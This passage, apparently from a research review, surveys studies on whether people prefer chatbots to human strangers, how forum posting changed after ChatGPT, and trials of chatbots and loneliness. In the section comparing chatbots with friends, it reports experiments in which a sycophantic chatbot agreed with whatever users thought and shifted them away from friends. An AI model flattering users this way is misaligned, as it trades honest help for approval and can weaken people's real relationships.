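Talking to the AI raised the share of people who wanted the AI by only about 2 points, while talking to a person lowered it by about 17. The two questions were worded slightly differently, so the comparison is rough. But most of the gap between 70.1% and 45.5% seems to come from people warming to human strangers rather than to the AI. The AI may have gained so little partly because so many people wanted it to begin with, leaving fewer to win over.

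*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), by several of the same researchers, argues that path dependence should be stronger for AI than for human relationships, because a chatbot is reliably good and takes little effort to talk to, and that the companies' business models amplify it. If anything, the five-minute chats suggest that a single conversation with an AI has a weaker pull than one with a person. But someone might easily talk to ChatGPT thirty times in a month and never confide in a stranger, so the AI's overall pull could still be stronger because the conversations are more frequent. The participants also answered straight after the chat, and the effect may fade.

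### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues looked for a longer-lasting effect in a study with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them at random to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Over the month, the share who would pick AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would pick a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The results depended heavily on what people had been talking about:

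| Daily topic | Would pick AI, day 1 to day 28 | Would pick a human, day 1 to day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

The study had no group that went without the chatbot, so the overall change could partly reflect something else that happened that month, or the effect of answering the same questions twice. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a French trial of the same length that did include people who carried on as usual, but that trial was designed to measure wellbeing. In the OpenAI study, the comparison between topics is more informative than the overall change, because the personal and non-personal groups both used ChatGPT every day. Interest in AI grew about 13 points more in the personal group.

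Even this comparison has a weakness, because the groups differed before the month began. In the personal group, 31.6% would already have picked AI, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal group. If the groups were about the same size, chance would rarely produce such a large gap. The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to drop out of the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, but that may not remove all the bias, because people who stay may also be easier to win over.

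Only 9.6% of the free-choice group's conversations were about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group, yet the free-choice group's interest in AI grew almost as much. A few such conversations may be enough to change people's preferences, or people may become more open to confiding in a chatbot they already find useful. The share of the free-choice group who would pick a human fell, but not significantly more than in the non-personal group.

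People were also more likely to pick AI at the end if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings or expressed affection. These are only correlations, since ChatGPT has more chances to comfort someone who tells it about their problems.

In a survey after a month of daily conversations, more than twice as many people said they would still pick a human as said they would pick AI. Shi and colleagues did not track whom participants actually turned to.

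### When the alternative is a friend

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people's friends, partners and relatives. The researchers first asked 228 people how much they would value different kinds of support in a conversation about a personal problem. Participants valued emotional support from someone close to them much more than from an AI, by 0.77 standard deviations, but valued information from either source roughly equally.

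In another experiment, 592 people named someone they would normally go to for advice, then discussed their problem with a chatbot. Half got a sycophantic chatbot, which agreed with whatever they thought, and half got a neutral one. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take more effort to make the person they had named understand (by 0.18 standard deviations), and felt more strongly than the others that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). This is the situation in the midnight model where someone tells a chatbot about a problem and no longer wants to ring a friend the next day. However, these were only expectations, and the researchers did not check whether people later talked to the person they had named.

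The team then followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom talked to a chatbot every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than that of people with the neutral chatbot. The effect wasn't concentrated among people with weak social ties, and people did not spend measurably less time with others. Because the comparison was with another chatbot, these results show the effect of flattery rather than of chatbots in general.

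People seem to like flattery from chatbots. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without saying which was which, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the chatbot they most wanted to keep talking to. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

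Human partners did better when people could stay in touch afterwards. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 new university students each day texted a random fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a sentence in a journal. Julia Freeland Fisher reports in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that 33% stayed in touch with their human partner after the trial, while 14% kept chatting with the bot. This is better evidence of preference than a survey answer, because nobody asked the students to continue. But new students are keen to make friends and could meet their partner in person, which may have favoured the human partners.

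In a randomised study of 297 people, Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026) found that talking to a person increased feelings of connection more than talking to a chatbot did. Both kinds of conversation lowered heart rate variability, a possible sign of physical effort, so talking to a chatbot may take more effort than it seems to.

### How far the stranger resembles someone on a forum

Shi's human listeners were like people on a forum. They were strangers with no special training, and both sides communicated anonymously by text. If people often prefer an AI to a stranger like this, they might also prefer it to posting on Reddit.

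But people on forums choose which posts to answer. Someone who replies to a post about a miscarriage may well have had one, whereas Shi's listeners had to respond to whatever their partner brought up. They were told to be supportive and neutral, with suggestions to validate feelings and ask open questions, both of which chatbots do very well. They weren't invited to talk about their own lives, even though personal experience is one of the main things forum members offer and chatbots lack. A forum post can also attract several replies, and people have time to think before writing them.

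The experiment also removed much of the difficulty of posting on a forum. If the software didn't find a human partner within three minutes, it switched the participant to the AI. The listener's job was to answer kindly, and nobody else was reading. A forum post may get no replies or a cruel one, and it may stay online for years. Shi's participants found strangers less judgemental than they had feared. Someone posting on a forum can't count on that, though they can read how its members replied to earlier posts.

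## Whether people post less on forums since ChatGPT appeared

If people often prefer an AI to a stranger, forums should have received fewer posts since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, new questions have fallen by about 99%. On Reddit, the most careful study found no fall in requests for practical advice, and its results for emotional support are unclear. Post counts are good evidence of what people choose, because people post for their own reasons rather than for a researcher. But they don't show what people did instead of posting.

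### Five estimates and what they compare

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) counted questions and answers on Stack Overflow, while *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted only questions.

Gao and Hahn studied 17 Reddit communities where people ask for advice (*The Impact of ChatGPT on People's Engagement with Online Advice Communities*, 2025). Burtch, Lee and Chen compared Stack Overflow with Reddit communities for software developers (*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, 2024). Koonchanok followed Reddit communities for students preparing for the SAT, an American university entrance exam (*Do Students Still Ask Each Other?*, 2026).

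| Study | Posts counted | Compared with | Change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Stack Overflow questions and answers | Four similar websites | −15% on average, −25% after about six months |
| Xue and colleagues | Stack Overflow questions | Comparisons within Stack Overflow | −14% on average, −28% by May 2023 |
| Gao and Hahn | Posts per member in Reddit advice communities | The same communities a year earlier | −8.3% |
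| Burtch and colleagues | Posts in Reddit developer communities | The same communities a year earlier | No detectable change |
| Koonchanok | Requests for explanations in Reddit SAT communities | Their own earlier trend | No immediate fall |

The two Stack Overflow estimates differ mostly because 25% is the gap after six months and 14% is an average. The two studies' averages are almost the same, and so are their figures for spring 2023. A smaller difference remains, because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found an average fall of 10% when they counted only questions, and chance could more easily explain that fall. Answers therefore probably fell more than questions.

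Ibrahim and Zaki calculated the 8.3% from Gao and Hahn's result, a fall of 0.227 posts a day for every 10,000 members. The number of posts per member also falls when a community gains members who only read, even if people write as many posts as before.

In the SAT communities, by contrast, students kept asking each other for explanations much as before, but their requests for strategy advice grew faster after ChatGPT's release. A student who can get a chatbot to explain an algebra problem may still want to hear how someone else planned the last month before the exam.

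### Separating ChatGPT's effect from older trends

A forum can lose posts for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, such as a new rule or warm spring weather. Researchers often account for this with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much posting changed on a forum that ChatGPT could plausibly replace, then subtract the change over the same months on forums it couldn't plausibly replace.

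Suppose a tax forum received 1,000 posts in spring 2022 and 880 in spring 2023, a fall of 12%. Over the same year, posts to some knitting forums fell by 5%, perhaps because people were drifting away from the whole site. Then:

estimated effect = change on the tax forum − change on the knitting forums = −12% − (−5%) = −7%

This is right only if the tax forum would also have lost 5% without ChatGPT. But it may have been shrinking faster than the knitting forums for years. We can check by pretending that ChatGPT came out a year earlier. Suppose that between spring 2021 and spring 2022, posts fell by 9% on the tax forum and by 2% on the knitting forums. The method again gives −7%, although ChatGPT had not been released. In that case, the 7% fall in 2023 is probably the old trend continuing. Researchers call the pretend release date a placebo date, after the dummy pills in drug trials.

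Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four sites where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute. Two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT did badly at the time, and two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had no official access to it. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by a third in six months, from about 60,000 to 40,000. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is smaller, at 25%, presumably because the other sites lost some posts too.

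Some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT, which would make the 25% estimate too low. The estimate would be too high if something else also drove people away from Stack Overflow but not from the forums it was compared with. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ended the comparison in mid-2023 because later models were good at mathematics and people in Russia and China could use some of them.

The Reddit studies by Gao and Hahn and by Burtch and colleagues compared communities with themselves a year earlier, which leaves more room for error. A decline that began before ChatGPT will look like harm from ChatGPT, and a community's existing growth may hide a real loss.

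### Requests for advice on Reddit

Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 informational communities, on subjects such as law, personal finance and computer problems, with 90 hobby communities. People there mostly post projects and photographs, which a chatbot can't replace. The researchers counted posts from December 2021 to May 2022 and again in the same six months a year later, so that seasonal habits wouldn't distort the result.

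Posts to the informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The margin of error runs from a 3.4% fall to a rise of about 14%, so posting may not have risen, but a fall as large as Gao and Hahn's 8.3% looks unlikely.

They then repeated the calculation at 66 placebo dates, going back to 2017. The average result for informational communities was close to zero, as expected if hobby communities are a fair comparison, but results for individual dates ranged from a 12% fall to a 10% rise. The 3.4% limit may therefore be a little too tight. They could have missed a fall of 5%, but would almost certainly have detected one of 25%.

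In the study's six curiosity communities, an old trend could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI. People go there for simple explanations or the name of a film they half remember, and a chatbot can often help with both. Posts fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities, a drop that chance would rarely produce. But at the placebo dates these communities had also lost about 18% a year on average, and none of the 66 dates showed a rise. People may have been taking these questions to search engines long before they took them to chatbots. ChatGPT could still have had a small effect, since the study would have missed a change in the trend of less than about 9%.

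### People looking for support

Chatbots' effect on the 29 support communities matters more for online social life. These communities cover grief, break-ups, loneliness, addiction and similar troubles, and people post there mainly to be heard. Their posts fell by 1.8% relative to the hobby communities, well within the margin of error. Taken alone, this result fits the fellowship prediction that such communities will keep their members.

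The placebo dates make the result harder to interpret. Before ChatGPT, the support communities had typically grown about 11% a year relative to the hobby communities. If that growth would otherwise have continued, something stopped it in 2023, and people confiding in ChatGPT is one possibility. But the placebo results ranged from a 17% fall to a 27% rise, so the trend doesn't reliably predict any particular year. The communities had also dipped in 2020 and recovered by late 2021, and the end of that recovery could explain the slowdown equally well.

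Early 2023 was also very early to look for an effect, because many people hadn't tried ChatGPT and those who had were getting used to a much weaker model. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore also compared 2021–22 with 2024–25. By the later period, posts to informational communities had risen by 24% relative to hobby communities, or by about 13% after allowing for the earlier trend. Posts to support communities had risen by about 10%, compared with the 21% or so expected from the earlier trend. Only one placebo comparison of this length was possible, so neither adjustment has a margin of error. Support communities fell short of their trend in both periods, which is a reason to keep watching them but only weak evidence that people have left for chatbots.

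Google may have caused much of the rise in informational posts. It signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and began showing AI summaries above its search results that May, so more people may have arrived at Reddit from a search and stayed to ask something. This might be hiding a fall caused by ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had reduced posting by 8.3%, other causes would have had to raise it by about 35% to produce the observed 24% rise (0.917 × 1.35 = 1.24). If ChatGPT had reduced posting by 25%, they would have had to raise it by about 65%. Ibrahim and Zaki cite one direct estimate of the AI summaries' effect, a 12% increase in comments with no detectable change in posts.

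### Posts and replies written by AI

A forum could also look busy because chatbots are writing the posts. To test for this, Ibrahim and Zaki ran 274,411 posts through software that scores how predictable the words are to a language model, since AI's wording tends to be more predictable than a person's. They also had four models write their own versions of 300 real posts to measure how differently AI's posts score. They could then estimate how much the AI-written share had grown without labeling individual posts.

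Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, that share grew by 2 to 3 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby ones. The gap would have had to be about 5 points for an 8.3% fall in human posting to be plausible. For three of the four models, the margin of error extends past 5 points, so the test makes a hidden fall unlikely but doesn't exclude it. The method also can't show how many Reddit posts AI writes overall, because an equal increase in every community would cancel out.

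The share of posts written by AI grew by 3 to 5 percentage points more in the support communities than in the hobby communities. Some of these posts may come from people who asked a chatbot to help them describe a divorce or a death. If so, the chatbot hasn't replaced the forum for them, because they still wanted other people to read about it.

AI writing is harder to detect in replies. Scores for 223,775 comments showed no extra growth in AI writing in informational communities. But the software could barely distinguish some newer models' comments from people's, so answers pasted from those models would usually go undetected.

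Readers value a reply less when they suspect AI helped to write it, which could matter to people deciding whether to post. By April 2023, 18 communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, had banned AI-written answers. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared them with similar communities that had no ban. Questions rose by 13% on average after a ban, but the share that got a satisfactory answer in the usual time fell by 3.3%.

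Both effects appeared only in communities outside science and technology, and questions increased most on topics where people expect some social contact. Questions and answers also became longer and more sociable after a ban. So people who want an answer from a person may post more when they can be fairly sure of getting one, even if it takes longer. Communities that chose a ban may also have had livelier members to begin with, although Ma and colleagues tried to match them with similar communities.

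### Who stopped posting

A community can get as many posts as before even if half its members have left for chatbots, as long as new people have replaced them. Researchers would have to follow individual accounts to detect this. Ibrahim and Zaki chose not to, because doing so might let someone identify the bereaved people and abuse survivors in their sample.

Findings from Stack Overflow and its sister sites seem to differ on whether newer members were more likely to stop posting. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of accounts asking questions on Stack Overflow rose after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that newer members were dropping out. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time posters fell by only 8% relative to the comparison sites, while posts by people with one to ten earlier posts fell by more than a fifth.

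A possible explanation is that newcomers still ask one question but no longer return. *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a study of seven Stack Exchange communities by Junlei Du and colleagues that supports this. In the communities whose questions AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active a year after joining fell by close to half, while the number of committed regulars barely changed. Many of those regulars first came with a basic question, so a community that keeps its regulars today may still have too few in ten years.

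Other evidence suggests that experts are leaving too. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced members cut back more on answering than on asking, and suggest that answering brings less recognition when fewer people visit. In the earlier model of a forum, losing people who answered questions left the remaining members worse off, and this seems to be happening on Stack Overflow.

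Steady posting on Reddit is also consistent with people asking chatbots many things they would never have posted, which would not reduce forum activity. Ibrahim and Zaki also suggest that a chatbot may help people draft a better question or rule out the obvious answers before they post. A public thread remains useful to the next person with the same problem, which may be why some people still start one.

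### Why Stack Overflow collapsed

KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts leave out deleted questions. Older months have had more time to lose questions, so the number of questions asked has probably fallen more steeply than the counts show. Deletions may also explain why published figures for the same month differ. For July 2026, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gives 1,442, while Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) gives 1,304.

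Nearly half of the fall in monthly questions on Stack Overflow since the 2014 peak came before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only cause. But the decline sped up after ChatGPT's release, from about 7% a year to about 70% a year.

One likely cause of the earlier decline is how the site treated newcomers. According to Huxiu, moderation became strict from 2014, and close to half of new users' questions were closed or marked down. An experiment from the months before ChatGPT's release shows that a warmer reception makes people slightly more likely to return. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, gave randomly chosen questions one or two anonymous upvotes. Within four weeks, 28.8% of the people who received them asked another question, compared with 27.1% of those who didn't. They were also more likely to answer somebody else's question (18.4% against 16.3%), and this effect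 was still present after twelve weeks.

Those effects are modest, but an upvote is also about the smallest kindness a stranger can offer online. Before 2022, beginners whose questions were closed as duplicates had few better places to ask the next one. ChatGPT let them ask without being told off. Strict moderation and AI probably made each other's effects worse, and we can't tell from post counts how much each is to blame.

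Stack Overflow's own decisions didn't help. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a moderators' strike in 2023 over unclear rules on AI and protests in 2024 after the company agreed to share data with OpenAI.

Programmers also took up AI early. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of respondents to its yearly survey who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Programmers can usually check a chatbot's answer by running the code, which is easier than checking an answer about whether a landlord may keep a deposit. Reddit's developer communities covered many of the same subjects as Stack Overflow but showed no decline, and Burtch and colleagues think stronger ties between members protected them. This is plausible, but the two sites also have different rules, and Reddit lets people chat, complain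 and joke as well as ask questions.

Easy questions have declined the most. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to grade a sample of questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. *Stack Overflow is not dead yet* (2026) also concludes that people increasingly bring harder problems to the site.

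These are shares of a total that had shrunk by 96%. If they held across the whole site, people asked roughly 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of about 86%. Programmers now take most of their hard questions elsewhere too. A Stack Overflow executive objected in October 2026 that people still use the site's knowledge in other ways, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). That may be true of its old answers, but people who get them through a chatbot aren't put in touch with anyone.

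For some people, that contact was the reason to visit. In *Anyone else seeing a drastic drop in community activity for Support forums?*, a discussion among people who run support forums, one member realised they no longer needed support and kept coming back because they recognised everyone there. Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 people, many recruited through online communities, and found that they used AI for convenience but still asked other people when a question was complicated or trust mattered.

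### Posting and time on social media

These studies cover question sites and Reddit communities, which are only part of online social life. None of them measures whether people who use chatbots post less or spend less time on Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. The results don't easily apply to those platforms, because a chatbot that can answer a tax question still can't replace the friends who would have commented on a holiday photo.

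Public posting on social media was already declining before ChatGPT's release, so a before-and-after comparison would have the same problem as with Reddit's curiosity communities.

The closest thing to a personal social media post in this research is a post on a Reddit community such as r/offmychest, where people say what is troubling them without necessarily asking a question. Ibrahim and Zaki included r/offmychest in their support communities, where the number of posts stayed roughly steady in 2023 when it might have been expected to grow. But people post there under an alias, to strangers. These counts wouldn't include someone who used to tell all their Facebook friends about a bad week and now tells ChatGPT.

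## Experiments that give people a chatbot to talk to

Counts of posts can't show whether someone who used to tell friends about a bad week and now tells ChatGPT is better or worse off. Comparing chatbot users with non-users wouldn't settle it either, because lonely people may be more likely to use chatbots. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who talks to a chatbot. With enough people, the groups start out about equally lonely, so a later difference between them probably comes from what they were assigned to do.

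Several teams have given people a chatbot to talk to, in trials lasting from 15 minutes to four weeks. People feel less lonely just after talking to a chatbot, but the evidence that this relief lasts is much weaker. In one of the largest trials, people who were told to talk to a chatbot every day for a month ended up lonelier than those who carried on as usual.

### Relief that lasts for minutes

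De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people recruited online to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A further group talked to a chatbot that posed as a person. Everyone rated how lonely they felt at that moment, before and afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
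|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Doing nothing meant having no device, no company and not even a pet, and it made people lonelier. How much the chatbot seems to help therefore depends heavily on the comparison:

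compared with doing nothing: −6.8 − 4.9 = −11.7

compared with YouTube: −6.8 − (−3.1) = −3.7

compared with a person: −6.8 − (−7.1) = +0.3

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot eased loneliness about as much as a person did and more than YouTube. The fall in loneliness was statistically significant in the chatbot group and narrowly missed significance in the YouTube group, but that doesn't establish a difference between the two. The gap between them was 3.7 points, and the paper's test statistics imply a margin of error of almost 5 points either way, so chance could explain it. The margin is wider still for the comparison with a person, where the chatbot might have been six points better or six points worse.

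The groups were small partly because the researchers excluded 305 of their 601 recruits, who had failed a comprehension check. Most of them seem to have misunderstood a confusing question, and the results were similar when the researchers included them. The figures for the disguised chatbot are less reliable because the analysis included only the 37% of people who talked to it and believed it was a person. Those people may also have been the ones who enjoyed the conversation most.

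Before the session, participants predicted how they would feel afterwards. Those assigned to the chatbot ended up less lonely than they had expected, while those assigned to a person had predicted their loneliness fairly accurately. The experiment took place in April 2023, when a third of the participants had never used a chatbot. Its chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, which is far weaker than today's models.

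De Freitas and colleagues then extended the experiment to a week. One group talked for 15 minutes a day to a GPT-4 chatbot that kept notes on earlier conversations and checked in if the user went quiet for two minutes. A control group only answered the loneliness questions each day. The week was finished by 314 people in the chatbot group and 362 in the control group.

A session lowered loneliness by about 6 points on average, from 36.6 to 30.7. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly steady after that, so people didn't tire of the chatbot within a week. But the relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. After a session, the chatbot group was roughly 5 points less lonely than the control group, which had no chatbot. That puts the control group's average at about 36, nearly the same as the chatbot group's average before a session.

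The control group also became less lonely, by about 1.4 points a day or 8.5 points over the week, although its members only answered questions. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have experienced the daily check-in as a kind of care. Participants may also answer differently the fifth time they see the same question. Without a control group, this fall would have looked like an effect of the chatbot. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Unless someone compared them with similar people who had no chatbot, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from talking to it.

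More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), probably because chatting took about 20 minutes a day and the control group's questions took less than two. Those who left may have benefited least from chatting. The fall within sessions is still hard to dismiss because it was measured in the same people before and after each one.

Another experiment by the same team tested which features of a chatbot reduce loneliness. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, a bot designed to be useless had no effect, a helpful bot without empathy reduced loneliness a little, and a friendly, empathetic one reduced it most. De Freitas and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to feeling heard. Chatbots also tend to do well at making people feel heard in studies that ask people to rate single replies.

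### A chatbot, a fellow student or a journal

In a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia, new students texted a fellow student, talked to a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Sam's designers meant it to be an ideal supportive friend who listened, validated feelings and checked in. The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and again on day 15. According to UBC, only those who had texted a fellow student reported lower loneliness at the end. Talking to Sam worked no better than keeping the journal.

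A column in the Catalan newspaper Ara says instead that loneliness fell somewhat in all three groups, and most among students who texted a person. Both accounts could be right if the drops in the other two groups were too small to distinguish from chance. New students may well become a little less lonely during their first term whatever they do.

Sam did improve students' mood. They reported less negative feeling after chatting with it than other students did after writing in their journals, but the chats didn't reduce loneliness after two weeks. De Freitas and colleagues found much the same pattern in their week-long experiment. Participants felt relief after each chat, but there was no sign that the relief built up.

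Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain why it helped less. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, thinks the difference is that people also need a chance to give support. Students were more likely to offer support in return when they texted a person, and Li argues that both receiving and giving support make people feel that they matter. If so, the lack of obligation that makes a chatbot easy to talk to is also a reason it doesn't relieve loneliness.

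That explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, because the human partners differed from Sam in several other ways. Students met their partner in person at the start, according to Metko, who summarised the trial for the newsletter BrainPost. They then spent two weeks texting someone they might run into at lunch. Freeland Fisher emphasises that the researchers gathered the students in a room, introduced them and gave them a reason to write, which is the part shy people find hardest. She also points out that the partners weren't really strangers, since all were first-year students at the same university.

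A student who has gained a possible friend has good reason to feel less left out, whether or not they have supported that person. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, suggested another explanation to Osmonbekov, which is that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense that another person knows them.

Some evidence also suggests that people can become less lonely without giving much back. De Freitas and colleagues cite an earlier programme in which trained callers phoned people two to five times a week for about ten minutes of empathetic conversation. After four weeks, the recipients were less lonely. They may sometimes have asked how the caller was, but the callers were presumably there to listen. To test Li's explanation directly, researchers could ask some human partners to accept support and others only to give it.

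The UBC trial also required little contact. Students in the chatbot and human groups only had to send one meaningful message a day, much less than the 15 minutes a day in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. More contact with Sam might have done more, though one message a day was enough to make a difference when students were messaging a person.

Most of the students weren't severely lonely at the start, according to PsyPost. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, notes that students have many opportunities to meet people, and thinks a chatbot could be more valuable to someone isolated, such as an elderly person. Without the chatbot, that person might be doing nothing rather than talking to a fellow student, and De Freitas and colleagues found the chatbot's largest advantage when they compared it with doing nothing.

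### Three weeks of Replika, four weeks of ChatGPT

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested Replika, a companion chatbot that people already use. They asked 183 Americans recruited online to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof and did their task on an average of 6.6 days out of 7, so a null result can't be explained by people ignoring the chatbot.

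The 78 people who finished the trial with Replika didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health from the 77 who had played word games. Social health here means how satisfied people are with their relationships and how much they feel they belong. The two groups also didn't differ in how much they thought their daily task had affected their relationships.

With groups of this size, though, the trial would usually have missed a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, or 4.5 points on the imaginary loneliness scale with a standard deviation of 10 points. Zhao and colleagues, who took AI assistants away from people, found an effect less than a quarter as large. Guingrich and Graziano's results therefore make it unlikely that three weeks of Replika greatly improves or harms the average person's social life, but they don't rule out smaller effects in either direction.

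One difference was that, after one week and again after two, people in the Replika group were more likely to say they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. They averaged about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.5 for the word-game group. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. Talking to Replika may have made people want more company, which would be good if it led them to contact a friend. It may also have reminded them of what they lacked. Their social health scores didn't change, so neither effect seems to have made much difference to their lives.

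People who had wanted company at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, for instance by crediting it with consciousness or feelings, but those who had scored as lonelier did not. People who saw Replika as humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships with friends and family.

People who bonded with Replika reported larger social benefits when asked directly about its influence, but their social health scores had not improved more than other people's. In the control group, people who thought the word games had something like a mind also reported larger effects on their social lives, although the link was weaker. Word games like Wordle probably had little effect on friendships, so part of the pattern may come from people who tend to give high ratings to everything.

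The 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which people became more willing to confide in AI, also measured loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the loneliness results for the 981 people who completed the trial. The researchers varied both the topic of conversation and the form of the chatbot. Three of the nine groups typed to ChatGPT, three spoke to a version with a neutral voice, and three spoke to a version with a livelier, more emotionally expressive voice.

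None of this made a significant difference to loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or compulsive use of it. An early version of the paper reported small differences, such as slightly more loneliness among people assigned personal topics and slightly less among those who used a voice. But those estimates compared people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, and the assignment itself affected how much time they spent. People typed for an average of 4.4 minutes a day and talked to the expressive voice for 6.2. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day therefore matches unusually keen text users with typical voice users, which partly undoes the randomisation.

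People who chose to spend longer with ChatGPT did worse on all four measures, whichever group they were in. At the end of the month they were lonelier and socialised less than lighter users who had started at the same level. This finding most suggests harm, but nobody assigned people to spend more time with the chatbot. A participant whose relationship broke up in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT for longer and be lonelier at the end, even if the talking did no harm. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day can't account for a breakup that happened later.

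Average loneliness fell very slightly over the month, and so did the time people spent with others. But every participant used ChatGPT, so holidays or the time of year could have caused both changes.

### A month of personal conversations in France

Fréget and colleagues did include people who carried on with their lives as usual. In early 2026 they told half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. Osmonbekov puts the sample at 12,365 people, more than ten times as many as in Fang's trial. Those told to use AI could choose ChatGPT, the French assistant Le Chat or any other AI tool, and could talk about their experiences, feelings, goals or worries. The researchers never saw the conversations.

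Compared with the control group, people told to talk to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressed feelings and ate dinner alone more often. They also spent less time with friends and family in person, according to Osmonbekov. According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), people in the control group continued their usual AI use and noted the days on which they talked about something personal. The experiment therefore measures the effect of talking to AI about personal matters more often, rather than of having AI at all.

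Despite all this, people on average rated the conversations as pleasant, and as more pleasant than the control group did. Osmonbekov writes at the start of the article that people thought the conversations went better than they would have with a human, but the researchers don't seem to have asked that in their questionnaire. The only conversations on its list of things to rate were personal ones with AI.

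Before collecting the data, Fréget and colleagues recorded the predictions of various explanations in their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026). Daily conversations might help people put their worries into words, in which case they would feel better and find the conversations pleasant. Or the conversations might keep people's attention on their problems, which psychologists call rumination, in which case they would feel worse and some would find the conversations less pleasant. The plan also included two possible effects on people's social lives. They might see more of others because they coped better with their feelings, or less of them because the chatbot was a convenient alternative.

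The results fit rumination and substitution best, except that people enjoyed what seems to have made them feel worse. Rumination can be pleasant when the listener is endlessly patient. Fréget told Osmonbekov that talking to AI may sometimes reinforce a grievance or prolong brooding, and leave someone slightly less inclined to go out, call somebody or have dinner with them. A chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel would be especially likely to have these effects, a possibility the plan also mentions.

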